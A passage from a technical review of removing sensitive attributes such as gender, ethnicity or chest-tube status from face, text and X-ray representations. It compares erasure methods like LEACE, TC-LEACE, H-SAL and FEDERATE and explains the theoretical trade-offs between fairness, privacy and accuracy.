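| Missed matches, women | 3.2% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| Missed matches, men | 1.7% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Removing gender almost equalised the false match rates. Öztürk and colleagues summarise the difference with a Gini index, which for two groups is the difference between the rates divided by their sum. The index fell from 0.29 to 0.04.

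Missed matches became more than twice as common for both women and men. Whether the two rates also became less equal depends on how the gap is measured. The difference between them grew from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, but the ratio of women's rate to men's fell from 1.9 to 1.7. The Gini index follows the ratio, so it improved slightly, from 0.31 to 0.27, even though the system now fails to recognise women 7.8% of the time instead of 3.2%.

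The table also suggests why the false match rates converged. Before removal, the rate within each group was above the overall rate of about one per thousand, so comparisons between a woman and a man must have had a far lower rate, which makes sense when templates encode gender. After removal, the rates within each group were close to the overall rate, so mixed pairs must have become about as easy to confuse as the others. With the overall rate unchanged, more false matches in mixed pairs meant fewer within each group, and the women's rate fell further because it started higher.

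If this explanation is right, any method that removes most gender information should have a similar effect, whether or not it was designed to. The last column of the table supports this with a simple control that keeps only the 22 directions along which templates vary most and never uses a gender label. The control leaked about as much gender information as TEMPER, and its false match rates were equally close across genders, so the gain in equality doesn't require an adversary. Adversarial training did preserve recognition better, since the control missed three times as many true matches as TEMPER.

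Öztürk and colleagues also measured false match rates for 13 versions of removal methods other than TEMPER. Seven left gender leakage at 80% or higher, and none of these brought women's and men's rates closer together. Without removal, women had 1.8 times as many false matches as men. LEACE and INLP left this ratio almost unchanged, four others raised it to between 2.2 and 2.7, and the seventh reversed it, so that men had 2.8 times as many as women. The remaining six versions and TEMPER all brought leakage below 60% and had ratios between 0.9 and 1.4.

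Stronger removal thus tended to go with narrower gaps, the opposite of the pattern on Paul and colleagues' age and eye tasks. This pattern comes from comparing different methods, so it may reflect how they work more than how much they remove. Low leakage alone also does not ensure narrower gaps. The public-code version of a method called DVPF cut ethnicity leakage from 90.0% to 35.7%, but the false match rate for African subjects rose from 1.4 to 2.1 times the average across groups.

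TEMPER did better on ethnicity. The Gini index of its false match rates across four groups fell from 0.30 to 0.12, and the false match rate for Caucasian subjects rose from a third of the average to about three-quarters. On the RFW photographs, at the threshold where the false match and missed match rates are equal, the index fell from 0.41 to 0.12, but both rates rose from 1.1% to 3.3%.

The improvement for gender did not carry over to RFW, where women and men already had similar false match rates before removal, with an index of 0.05. After removal, the index was 0.06 at the equal-error threshold, and at a stricter threshold it rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Removal can evidently equalise false match rates that start out unequal, but it helps little when they are already similar.

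### Removing more directions from text representations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, varied the number of directions deleted from finished representations, using data from four Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Their models predict whether readers rated an answer as helpful. The groups are defined by the answer writer's gender, country, reputation on the site, level of activity or type of display name. The deletion is meant to remove information about the same attribute that defines the groups, unlike in Paul and colleagues' design.

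The method, H-SAL, uses authors' short descriptions of themselves instead of attribute labels. These descriptions can reveal a lot about the attributes. Classifiers predicted authors' gender (itself inferred from their names) from StackOverflow profiles with 73% to 74% accuracy. H-SAL removes the attribute information in three steps.

1. A language model converts each answer, with its question, into one vector and the author's profile into another.
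2. A matrix calculation (a singular value decomposition of the covariances between the two vectors) ranks the directions in the answer vectors by how strongly they vary with the profile vectors.
3. The method deletes the top k directions. A new classifier then learns to predict helpfulness from what is left.

Profile vectors give many more such directions than a two-group attribute does, so Shao and colleagues could test values of k from 5 to 50. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random.

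The table shows gaps in true positive rate, in percentage points, averaged over three language models. Each pair lists the gap after H-SAL first and the gap after random deletion second. For attributes with two groups, the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. For country, it is twice the standard deviation of the rates across five countries. Shao and colleagues combine the gaps for helpful and unhelpful answers into one figure.

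| Site and attribute | None deleted | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 24 | k = 45 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow, reputation | 8.6 | 2.1 / 8.5 | 1.5 / 8.6 | 0.7 / 8.0 | 0.3 / 7.8 | 0.3 / 7.7 |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 7.0 / 9.7 | 4.1 / 9.3 | 3.8 / 9.3 | 4.2 / 9.3 |
| English, activity | 9.6 | 7.0 / 10.1 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 7.0 / 9.3 | 7.2 / 8.8 | 6.5 / 7.6 |
| English, country | 10.1 | 7.4 / 10.5 | 8.1 / 9.1 | 7.4 / 8.3 | 8.9 / 8.8 | 9.4 / 9.2 |
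| StackOverflow, gender | 0.3 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 1.4 / 1.2 | 1.5 / 0.8 |

Reputation on StackOverflow is the clearest success. Deleting five directions removed three-quarters of the gap, and deleting 45 removed nearly all of it, while deleting random directions barely changed it. Deleting 50 directions with H-SAL narrowed the average gap in 19 of the 20 combinations of site and attribute, and did better than random deletion in 18.

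Deleting more directions did not always reduce the gap. For country on the English site, the gap fell to 7.4 points after five directions and then rose again to 9.4, slightly above the random control. These figures are averages, and the results differed between language models. With 50 directions deleted, the gap for BERT, the smallest of the three, fell from 13.0 to 6.3 points, while the gap for Llama rose from 6.5 to 10.9. For activity on the same site, deleting 50 directions reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but random deletion accounts for 2.0 of them, which without the control would have looked like an effect of removing information about the authors.

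The increase in the gender gap on StackOverflow from 0.3 to 1.5 points is weak evidence of harm. A gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink, and random deletion increased it too. The test groups are small, with 854 authors of each gender on StackOverflow and 266 on the English site. If each author contributed one answer, the standard error of a difference in true positive rates would be about three points on StackOverflow and six on the English site.

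Accuracy fell as the gaps narrowed. On StackOverflow, deleting 50 directions lowered accuracy in the reputation experiment from 69.2% to 67.5%. In the country experiment on the Mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Chance was 50% because helpful and unhelpful answers were equally common, so this drop removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Random deletion barely changed accuracy on that site (60.9%).

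One weakness of the random-direction control is that it matches H-SAL in the number of directions deleted but not in the amount of useful information lost. Fifty random directions out of the 4,096 in a Llama vector contain about 1% of the variation on average, whereas H-SAL picks directions that covary strongly with another variable. A classifier left with less information about helpfulness may also have smaller gaps because it makes more errors in every group. A control that lost as much accuracy as H-SAL would better test whether this explains any smaller gaps under H-SAL.

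Shao and colleagues also did not measure how well an attacker could predict the attributes after the deletion. Their results show that deleting more of these directions often makes treatment more equal, but not how much privacy the deletion provides. LEACE failed against a neural network on face templates, which is a reason for caution about any privacy gain.

### Adding noise to adversarial training

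None of the methods so far guarantees a limit on what a stronger attacker could learn. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues, 2022) combines an adversary with random noise to get such a limit. Its method, FEDERATE, rescales each text's vector so that the absolute values of its coordinates add up to 1, then adds noise to every coordinate. The task classifier and the adversary both receive the noisy vector, and gradient reversal trains the encoder as before.

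The noise provides local differential privacy, which protects the text that a person submits to the model. (The more common form, discussed earlier, protects the records used for training.) For any two texts x and x′ and any output o, the noisy encoder M satisfies

Pr[M(x) = o] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = o]

so no output is much more likely under one text than under another. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Two rescaled vectors can differ by at most 2 when one adds up the differences over all coordinates, and noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε is therefore enough.

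Maheshwari and colleagues found that two earlier papers got this step wrong by scaling each coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, then treating 1 as the largest possible total difference. With D coordinates, the total can be as large as D, so the true ε is D times the published one. For a vector with 768 coordinates, a reported ε of 1 would actually be 768, which gives almost no privacy protection.

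Maheshwari and colleagues tested FEDERATE on tweets, short biographies, celebrity photographs and census records. They report that it produced less leakage and smaller true positive rate gaps than adversarial training alone, noise alone or INLP, with comparable accuracy. Adding noise to adversarial training made the training more stable and greatly reduced what a newly trained attacker could recover from the representations. The adversary improved accuracy and fairness, which had suffered in the earlier noise-only approach. They conclude that privacy and fairness can reinforce each other.

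That conclusion needs some care because the reported fairness partly results from how they chose the models. For a given allowance of lost accuracy on validation data, they looked for trained models with smaller gaps. However, they applied the same procedure to the competing methods, and FEDERATE outperformed them at every allowance on the tweets.

The guarantee also treats the sensitive attribute and the task alike, whereas the method as a whole favours the task. The inequality means that nobody can predict a two-group attribute from the noisy vector with a balanced accuracy above e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. Because the inequality covers every pair of texts, the same ceiling applies to a yes/no task such as sentiment. A model that reaches 90% on a balanced task needs an ε of at least 2.2, and at that ε the guarantee also allows an attacker to reach 90% on gender or race. If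 the measured leakage is much lower, it is because the adversary trained the encoder to favour the task over the attribute, and that has to be tested with strong attackers. Maheshwari and colleagues used a two-layer classifier.

This result does not necessarily conflict with studies in which differential privacy made models less fair, because those studies protected the training records. Limiting the influence of any one record can leave a model with too little information about small groups. FEDERATE instead adds noise to each person's representation, then uses an adversary to train the encoder to make the groups look alike.

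### Does fairness training protect privacy?

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) examine the reverse question, how training a model to be fair affects privacy, in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*. They argue that fairness training also protects the sensitive attribute, with no loss of accuracy beyond what that training already causes. They assume an attacker who can query the model and see its predictions but not its internal representation. If the predictions have the same distribution for women and men, as demographic parity requires of decisions, a prediction reveals nothing about a person's gender.

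Aalmoes and colleagues tested the argument on census, criminal justice, medical and face data with two fairness methods. One trains the model against an adversary that tries to infer the sensitive attribute from the model's predictions. The other solves a constrained optimisation problem and chooses at random among several resulting classifiers. To make the test harder, they adjusted their attack for unequal group sizes (90% of people in the census data are white) by choosing the cut-off that best balances its errors on the two groups. Both fairness methods were effective against the attack.

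Tian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2025, using attacks that compare a fair model's scores with those of the ordinary model it replaced. An invented example shows how both findings can be correct. Suppose an ordinary hiring model gives women scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5 and men scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. Fairness training then raises every woman's score by 0.1 and lowers every man's by 0.1. Both groups' scores are now spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, so an attacker who sees only the new scores can only guess a person's gender. An attacker who also has the person's old score can subtract it from the new one and identify their gender without error.

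Real models don't shift everyone by the same amount, so the attack is imperfect in practice. Still, the example shows that the disagreement depends on whether the attacker has one set of predictions or two. Aalmoes and colleagues' argument holds when nobody can compare the fair model with an ordinary one. But a company that makes an existing service fairer cannot recall the scores it has already given out, and customers or competitors may have stored them. Neither kind of attack uses the representation, which can still reveal gender after fairness training.

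## What does an association between task and attribute make unavoidable?

Removing an attribute usually lowers task performance. Poor training or a crude method can explain part of the drop, but part is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are associated in the data. If 50% of men and 40% of women are qualified for a job, knowing whether someone is qualified gives some information about their gender, so no representation can identify exactly who is qualified and hide gender completely. Several theorems quantify this conflict, but they guarantee less than a leakage figure might suggest, and they don't settle which inferences need to be hidden.

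### One distance limits both leakage and unequal treatment

The representations of all women form one probability distribution, and those of all men another. The total variation distance d between the two is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of vectors. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no vector could belong to both a woman and a man. Here is an invented case in which only three vectors occur:

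| Vector | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The set containing only C has a probability of 20% for women and 40% for men. No other set gives a larger difference, so d is 0.20.

An attacker who sees a vector can only decide which gender to guess for it. Let E be the set of vectors for which the attacker answers "man", and let P_w and P_m be the two distributions. The attacker is right about a share P_m(E) of the men and a share 1 − P_w(E) of the women, so the balanced accuracy is

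½ [P_m(E) + 1 − P_w(E)] = ½ + ½ [P_m(E) − P_w(E)]

The last bracket is at most d, and the best attacker chooses E so that it equals d. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + d)/2, or 60% in the example.

A yes/no task classifier also picks out a set of vectors, those it labels "yes". Its demographic parity gap is the difference between P_m and P_w on that set, so the gap cannot exceed d either. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) makes the same point by using the classifier as an attacker. Anyone could guess gender by copying or reversing its outputs, and the best attacker does at least as well. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) shows that some decision rule reaches this limit.

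The distance d limits how unequally anybody could treat the groups based on the representation, but a classifier trained for the task may treat them much less unequally than that. In the hiring example from the beginning, the attacker answered "man" for 30% of the women and 90% of the men. If the company had used those answers to choose whom to interview, the parity gap would have been 60 points, compared with 16 for the actual model.

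### The errors that parity requires

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, used this distance to prove a lower bound on errors. Let Δ be the difference between the groups' base rates. For every classifier that uses the representation,

women's error rate + men's error rate ≥ Δ − d

The proof takes three steps.

1. Within a group, the share of people selected can differ from the base rate by at most the group's error rate. Each wrongly selected person raises the share by one person, each wrongly rejected person lowers it by one, and correct decisions leave it alone.
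2. The shares selected in the two groups differ by at most d, as shown above.
3. One can get from the women's base rate to the men's by way of the two selection shares. The three stages of that path are at most as long as the women's error rate, d and the men's error rate, and together they have to cover Δ.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives base rates of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women in the Adult census data, the usual benchmark for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The difference before rounding is 0.1945. If the best possible attacker has a balanced accuracy of 55%, then d is 0.10 and no classifier can have a parity gap above 10 points. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 0.0945, so at least one group has an error rate of 4.7% or more.

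If gender were hidden perfectly, the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 19.45%, so at least one group would have an error rate of 9.7% or more. Once the best attacker reaches 59.7%, the bound no longer requires any errors.

Overall accuracy can hide much of this, because the bound gives both groups equal weight regardless of size. Women make up 33.2% of the Adult records. If all the required errors in the 55% case fell on women, their error rate would be 9.45%, but the overall error rate would be only 3.1%.

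The base-rate difference also depends on how the label is defined. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reconstructed the Adult data with other income thresholds and measured how much accuracy various methods lost in reaching demographic parity. The loss was much larger with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. The accuracy loss measured on Adult therefore depends partly on the threshold its creators happened to choose.

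### How much of an observed loss the bound explains

Zhao and Gordon also ran a small weight sweep on a cleaned version of Adult, in which the base rates are 31.0% and 11.3%. They trained a network to predict income against an adversary that predicted gender from the network's last hidden layer.

| Privacy weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
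| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

These results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theorem, as they note, but the theorem doesn't explain the rise in errors. Even with perfect parity, the two error rates would only have to add up to at least 19.7%, and the ordinary model's already added up to 27.5%.

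The bound compares a classifier with perfect prediction, which is not achievable for income. A classifier that already makes errors can often equalise its selection rates with few extra errors, by changing decisions where both outcomes were almost equally likely. If a person with a given record has a 55% chance of a high income, answering "no" instead of "yes" raises the chance of an error from 45% to 55%. If the label were certain, the same change would raise it from 0% to 100%. This probably explains why, at a weight of 5, the gap fell by almost 16 points while overall error rose by only 0.9 points.

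The step from 5 to 50 doesn't seem worthwhile, because it shrank the gap by only another 0.4 points and raised overall error by 3.5 points. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have no gap and an error rate of about 25%, and the last setting is about halfway to that result.

### A measured attacker gives the wrong kind of limit

All these calculations depend on the accuracy of the best possible attacker. If the strongest attacker that researchers have trained is 55% accurate, then d is at least 0.10, ignoring sampling error, but it might be 0.30 or 0.90.

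Both theorems need an upper limit on d, but a measured score gives only a lower one. A measured 55% shows that at least one classifier, the attacker itself, has a parity gap of 10 points, but a future classifier's gap could be far larger. Because the error bound weakens as d grows, the same score shows that the bound can require at most 0.0945 (9.45 points) of error. It could require far less, and it requires none if d is 0.1945 or more.

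On face templates edited with LEACE, the linear attacker scored 48.0%, or 52.0% with its answers reversed. Taking 52.0% as the best possible score would lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that no classifier could have a parity gap above 4 points. The neural network scored 96.0%, so d is at least 0.92.

A cap must hold for every attacker, including those nobody has tried. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) gets one by restricting the encoder. A decision tree sorts people into a fixed number of cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same vector. The best an attacker can do is guess, for each cell, the group with the larger share of its members there. Researchers can count each group's members in each cell of a sample, then use confidence intervals to turn the counts into an upper limit on any attacker's balanced accuracy that holds with high probability. An ordinary network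 gives nearly every person a different vector, so it has no shared cells in which to count people. *FARE* reports that its guaranteed limits are often comparable to the gaps that earlier methods measured without a guarantee.

Adding random noise is the other way to limit unequal treatment. FEDERATE combines noise with an adversary, and its privacy guarantee keeps every attacker's balanced accuracy below 73% when ε is 1. That caps d at 0.46, a loose but guaranteed limit.

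### Hiding everything, or only what the label does not reveal

One could require the representation to be independent of gender among people with the same true label, instead of fully independent of gender. It may then still reveal some information about gender, but no more than the true label (whether someone is qualified) does. When base rates differ between genders, no informative score can satisfy both this condition and full independence.

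Suppose a classifier selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, in both groups. With base rates of 40% for women and 50% for men, it selects 44% of the women and 50% of the men. In general, a classifier with the same true positive rate and false positive rate for both groups has

parity gap = Δ × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

which is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 here. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, in which case it is useless. To close the 6-point gap, a useful classifier has to treat equally qualified women and men differently, for example by rejecting more of the qualified men. This also means that whoever sees the decision and knows that the person is qualified learns something about their gender.

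In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) aim to match the groups' representations within each true label. They train two adversaries, one on people with a positive label and one on people with a negative label. If the representations match in both cases, the required minimum error disappears and, by the formula above, the parity gap is at most Δ.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Adult, other methods left a difference of about 12 points between women's and men's error rates. With a privacy weight of 1,000, the new method reduced this difference almost to zero, but errors increased. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to their task loss, which gives both labels equal importance even though only a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with nearly as many positive as negative labels,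 their method lost less performance than the others.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

A hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs faces the same choice. He and colleagues studied it using 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, the usual treatment for a collapsed lung. Of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung, 1,253 show a tube, compared with 170 of the other 16,041. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

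Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube without seeing a vector, which He and colleagues call imputation. Its AUROC is the probability that the diagnosis ranks a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, with ties counting half. In 78% of such pairs, only the patient with the tube has a collapsed lung, so the ranking is correct. The ranking is wrong in 1% of pairs and tied in the other 20%, which gives an AUROC of 0.886.

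Conditional leakage is what the vectors reveal about tubes beyond what the diagnosis reveals. He and colleagues measure it with an attacker who knows the diagnosis and must tell which patients with the same diagnosis have tubes. The attacker's conditional AUROC is 0.5 if the vectors reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

The score of an ordinary attack on the vectors combines the two sources. If it is above 0.886, the vectors must have conditional leakage, because a vector that reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis cannot predict the attribute better than the diagnosis does. A score below 0.886 doesn't rule out conditional leakage, since the attacker may do badly on pairs with different diagnoses but well on pairs with the same one.

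### Why LEACE hurts the diagnosis and still leaks

The central result, Proposition 1, has a linear part and a general part. The linear part concerns vectors that LEACE has edited so that patients with and without tubes have the same mean. If tube and diagnosis are associated, no linear score on such vectors can have both of these properties:

- its average differs between patients with and without a collapsed lung
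- among patients with the same diagnosis, its average is the same with and without a tube

The hospital's percentages illustrate the proof. If a score had both properties, averaging 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else regardless of tube status, it would average 0.88 over all patients with tubes and 0.11 over those without. But when the two groups have equal mean vectors, every linear classifier gives them equal average scores, so this score cannot exist.

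A linear score that still detects collapsed lungs has to cancel the difference of 0.77. Suppose it keeps the same separation of 1 between the diagnoses in both groups. Then patients with tubes must score 0.77 lower than other patients with the same diagnosis:

| Average score | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 |

The shift harms both utility and privacy. Patients with a treated collapsed lung now score 0.23, close to the 0 of patients with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube, so the classifier easily confuses the two groups. There is also conditional leakage, because among patients with the same diagnosis, a low score suggests that the patient has a tube.

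The general part of the proposition applies to nonlinear scores as well as linear ones. If the vectors are fully independent of tube status, no informative score can be independent of tube status given the diagnosis. This is the same conflict as in the hiring example, so a stronger eraser with the same goal would not avoid it.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues therefore change the goal. Their eraser, TC-LEACE, finds the direction that correlates with the tube among patients with a collapsed lung, and does the same among patients without one. After rescaling the vectors as LEACE does, it removes both directions, which largely preserves the difference between the diagnoses. The hospital needs both labels to fit the eraser, but neither to apply it to a new patient's vector.

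They compared the two erasers on vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and always tested on patients whose images were not used to fit the eraser or the classifiers. The table gives AUROCs.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
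| Inferring the tube from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Inferring the tube within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042, but their conditional leakage was practically the same (difference −0.004, 95% interval −0.021 to 0.014). For linear classifiers, then, most of the utility loss from LEACE added no protection for information that the diagnosis doesn't already reveal.

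The losses occurred where the proposition predicts. When the linear classifier had to distinguish treated collapsed lungs from images showing neither condition, its AUROC fell from 0.949 before erasure to 0.614 after LEACE. For untreated collapsed lungs, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. The original 0.949 partly reflects a shortcut, because a classifier can recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube, with an AUROC of 0.854, so preserving the shortcut cannot be its only advantage.

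The LEACE vectors would have passed two common checks. A linear attacker tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees, and the attack on new patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could infer the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. Based on the third row of the table, an auditor would also rate TC-LEACE as leakier than LEACE, although the extra inference there comes from the diagnosis.

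He and colleagues also tested a published method that makes conditional leakage worse. The method computes the average difference between the vectors of patients with and without tubes and subtracts the part associated with the tube from each vector. Much of that difference comes from the collapsed lungs, so the subtraction moves the vectors of treated patients away from those of untreated patients with the same diagnosis. A neural-network attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

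### What stays out of reach for a linear method

Neither eraser protects against neural networks, which reached conditional AUROCs of about 0.77. A linear attacker reached 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE's slight disadvantage arose among patients without a collapsed lung, for whom it had only about 100 images with tubes to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the vectors to be released, the linear attacker's AUROC fell to chance within both diagnoses (0.502 and 0.483), compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

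The loss of utility is also mostly limited to linear classifiers. A neural network trained on the LEACE vectors lost only 0.021 in detecting collapsed lungs, because the information was still there in a form that linear classifiers cannot use. Training a neural network therefore lets a recipient avoid most of the loss, but it also lets an attacker get around most of the protection. The constraint in the linear part of Proposition 1 is real, but it applies only to people who use linear classifiers.

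The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single hospital and one pair of labels. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. He and colleagues had explored these data before fixing their analysis plan, and their margin for calling two leakage figures similar was wide, at 0.0785. With vectors from two other networks, the conditional AUROC was 0.025 and 0.023 higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. These differences were statistically detectable but small enough for the figures to count as similar under that margin. TC-LEACE again avoided about three-quarters of the utility loss caused by LEACE.

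### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

He and colleagues used CelebA, whose photographs carry 40 yes/no labels each, to test how the effects depend on the strength of the association. They chose 100 pairs of labels in advance, with one label as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute, though few of the labels are sensitive in themselves. Of these pairs, 85 had enough photographs of every combination of the two labels. The strength of association is the difference in the task's base rate between people with and without the attribute. It was 0.77 for the X-rays and ranged from 0 to 0.684 in CelebA, where smiling and high cheekbones had the strongest association. Most pairs had only a weak one.

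Conditional leakage remained after LEACE in all four image networks tested, with average conditional AUROCs between 0.860 and 0.900. The remaining above-chance leakage was 91.5% to 97.3% of that in the original vectors.

The benefit of TC-LEACE was less clear. He and colleagues hypothesized in advance that, averaged over all pairs, it would reduce the linear classifier's loss on comparisons between people with and without the attribute. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, depending on the network. But after correction for the twelve tests they ran, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, so the results did not support the hypothesis.

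This is at most weak evidence against the method. TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the loss in the third of pairs with the strongest association, made almost no difference in the middle third, and did very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, perhaps because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. One would expect this pattern from the proposition, under which the shift in scores is proportional to the association. However, the breakdown by thirds was descriptive, and the planned test covered the average. The method's advantage is well supported for one strongly associated medical pair and plausible for others like it.

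From the original vectors alone, He and colleagues could predict how much LEACE would reduce task performance on those comparisons, to within about 0.003 on average. A data owner can therefore estimate, before erasing anything, how much performance recipients who use linear models will lose.

### Why a useful representation must reveal something

TC-LEACE protects one named attribute. A more ambitious aim is a representation that reveals nothing beyond the task label. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that no useful representation can achieve this if the labels are uncertain.

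The theorem compares two ratios, utility and leakage. Utility is the accuracy of predicting the task label from the representation, divided by the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Leakage is the accuracy of an attacker who has the representation and the true task label, divided by the accuracy of one who has only the label. The theorem states that, for some attribute, leakage is at least as large as utility. For example, if a representation raises accuracy at recognising smiles from 50% to 80%, a ratio of 1.6, then for some attribute an attacker with the representation and the smile label guesses correctly at least 1.6 times as often as one with only the label.

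The proof assumes that any input could have received any label, as when annotators disagree about what counts as a smile, so knowing the label never rules out a photograph. In the worst case, the label therefore doesn't help an attacker identify the photograph behind the representation, and everything the representation reveals about the photograph counts as leakage. This leakage is at least as large as what the representation reveals about the label, because the label depends on the photograph.

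If the input determined the label exactly, one could release the label itself as the representation, which would be perfectly useful for the task and reveal nothing extra. When the input leaves the label uncertain, a prediction can differ from the label. If a representation indicates that a face appears to be smiling, but an annotator labelled it as not smiling, the representation reveals something about the photograph that the label does not.

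This example also shows that the theorem does not establish which attribute must leak. It could be as harmless as looking like a smile, and nothing in the proof implies that it is gender. Stadler and colleagues note that the trade-off might be milder for a narrower class of attributes.

Experiments by Stadler and colleagues suggest that ordinary attributes leak in practice. Using 13,143 labelled face photographs, they trained a network to recognise each of 12 attributes in turn. They then trained a new network with gradient reversal, at a weight of 100, to hide whichever other attribute had leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every case the leakage ratio of some other attribute exceeded the utility ratio. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. A weight sweep reported for gender alone would not reveal it.

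### Which losses a better method could avoid

If a data owner insists on full independence from the attribute and base rates differ between groups, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. Equally qualified people must also be treated differently in some way, unless the scores are useless. No training method, loss weight or network can change this. Similarly, no one can publish accurate diagnoses and also stop people from drawing conclusions about treatment from them.

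The minimum error can be higher than Zhao and Gordon's bound, because the inputs may not determine the label. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) defines the stricter standard as the lowest prediction error that any representation can achieve for a given limit on d, assuming the best possible classifier. The limit makes any increase from the lowest error achievable with the original inputs to this error unavoidable. Any further error is due to the method or its training.

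By that standard, the 3.5 points of error added by raising the weight from 5 to 50 on Adult look avoidable, because the parity gap barely changed. But the gap isn't d, so the stronger adversary may have removed information that this one classifier never used. Without a limit on how well the best attacker can do, nobody can tell whether the higher weight improved privacy.

On the X-rays, what was avoidable depends on the owner's goal. Stopping all linear inference of the tube means accepting a shift in linear scores like the one LEACE caused. If the owner only wants to hide what the diagnosis doesn't already reveal, TC-LEACE could have avoided about three-quarters of the linear classifier's loss. When base rates are equal, Zhao and Gordon's bound doesn't force any errors, so any loss or unequal treatment must have another cause.

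## Why can stronger removal make treatment less equal?

Hiding a sensitive attribute can widen the gap between groups if the model needs that attribute to treat them equally. If a symptom points to one disease in women and another in men, a doctor who doesn't know the patient's sex will make more mistakes, probably mostly with patients of the sex the doctor sees less often.

The patient's sex is then a bias-relevant signal, meaning information about group membership that a model needs to apply the right rule to each group or that a fairness loss needs to correct a gap.

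### Two groups that need different rules

An invented example shows how a little extra removal can create a large gap between groups. Group A makes up 80% of people and group B 20%, and half of each group has a positive label. The representation holds two bits, U and V, each equal to 1 for half of each group. In group A, U equals the label for 90% of people and V is random noise. In group B, V equals the label for 90% of people and U is random noise. The representation also holds a marker that correctly indicates the person's group with probability p.

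U and V have the same distribution in both groups, so only the marker helps an attacker, whose best balanced accuracy is p. A larger privacy weight lowers p from 100% towards 50%.

The classifier can follow U and V when they agree. When they disagree, it has to guess the group. If the marker indicates A, A is the better guess. The marker can indicate B either because the person is in B and the marker is right, which has probability 0.2p, or because the person is in A and the marker is wrong, which has probability 0.8(1 − p). B is more likely only if p is above 0.8.

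Above that threshold, the most accurate classifier uses U when the marker names A and V when it names B. It picks the informative bit with probability p and a noise bit otherwise, so the true positive rate in each group is

0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p

Below the threshold, the marker is too weak to outweigh A's larger size, so the most accurate classifier always uses U. Its true positive rate is then 90% in A and 50% in B.

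| Marker correct (= leakage) | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy | Best accuracy with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 86% | 86% | 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 81% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 0 | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| 79% | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82% | 81.6% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82% | 78% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82% | 70% |

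Between the 81% and 79% rows, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points because a small gain for the large group almost cancels a big loss for the small group. Someone who monitors only overall accuracy and selection rates would miss this loss, since the classifier selects half of each group in every row and the demographic parity gap is therefore always zero.

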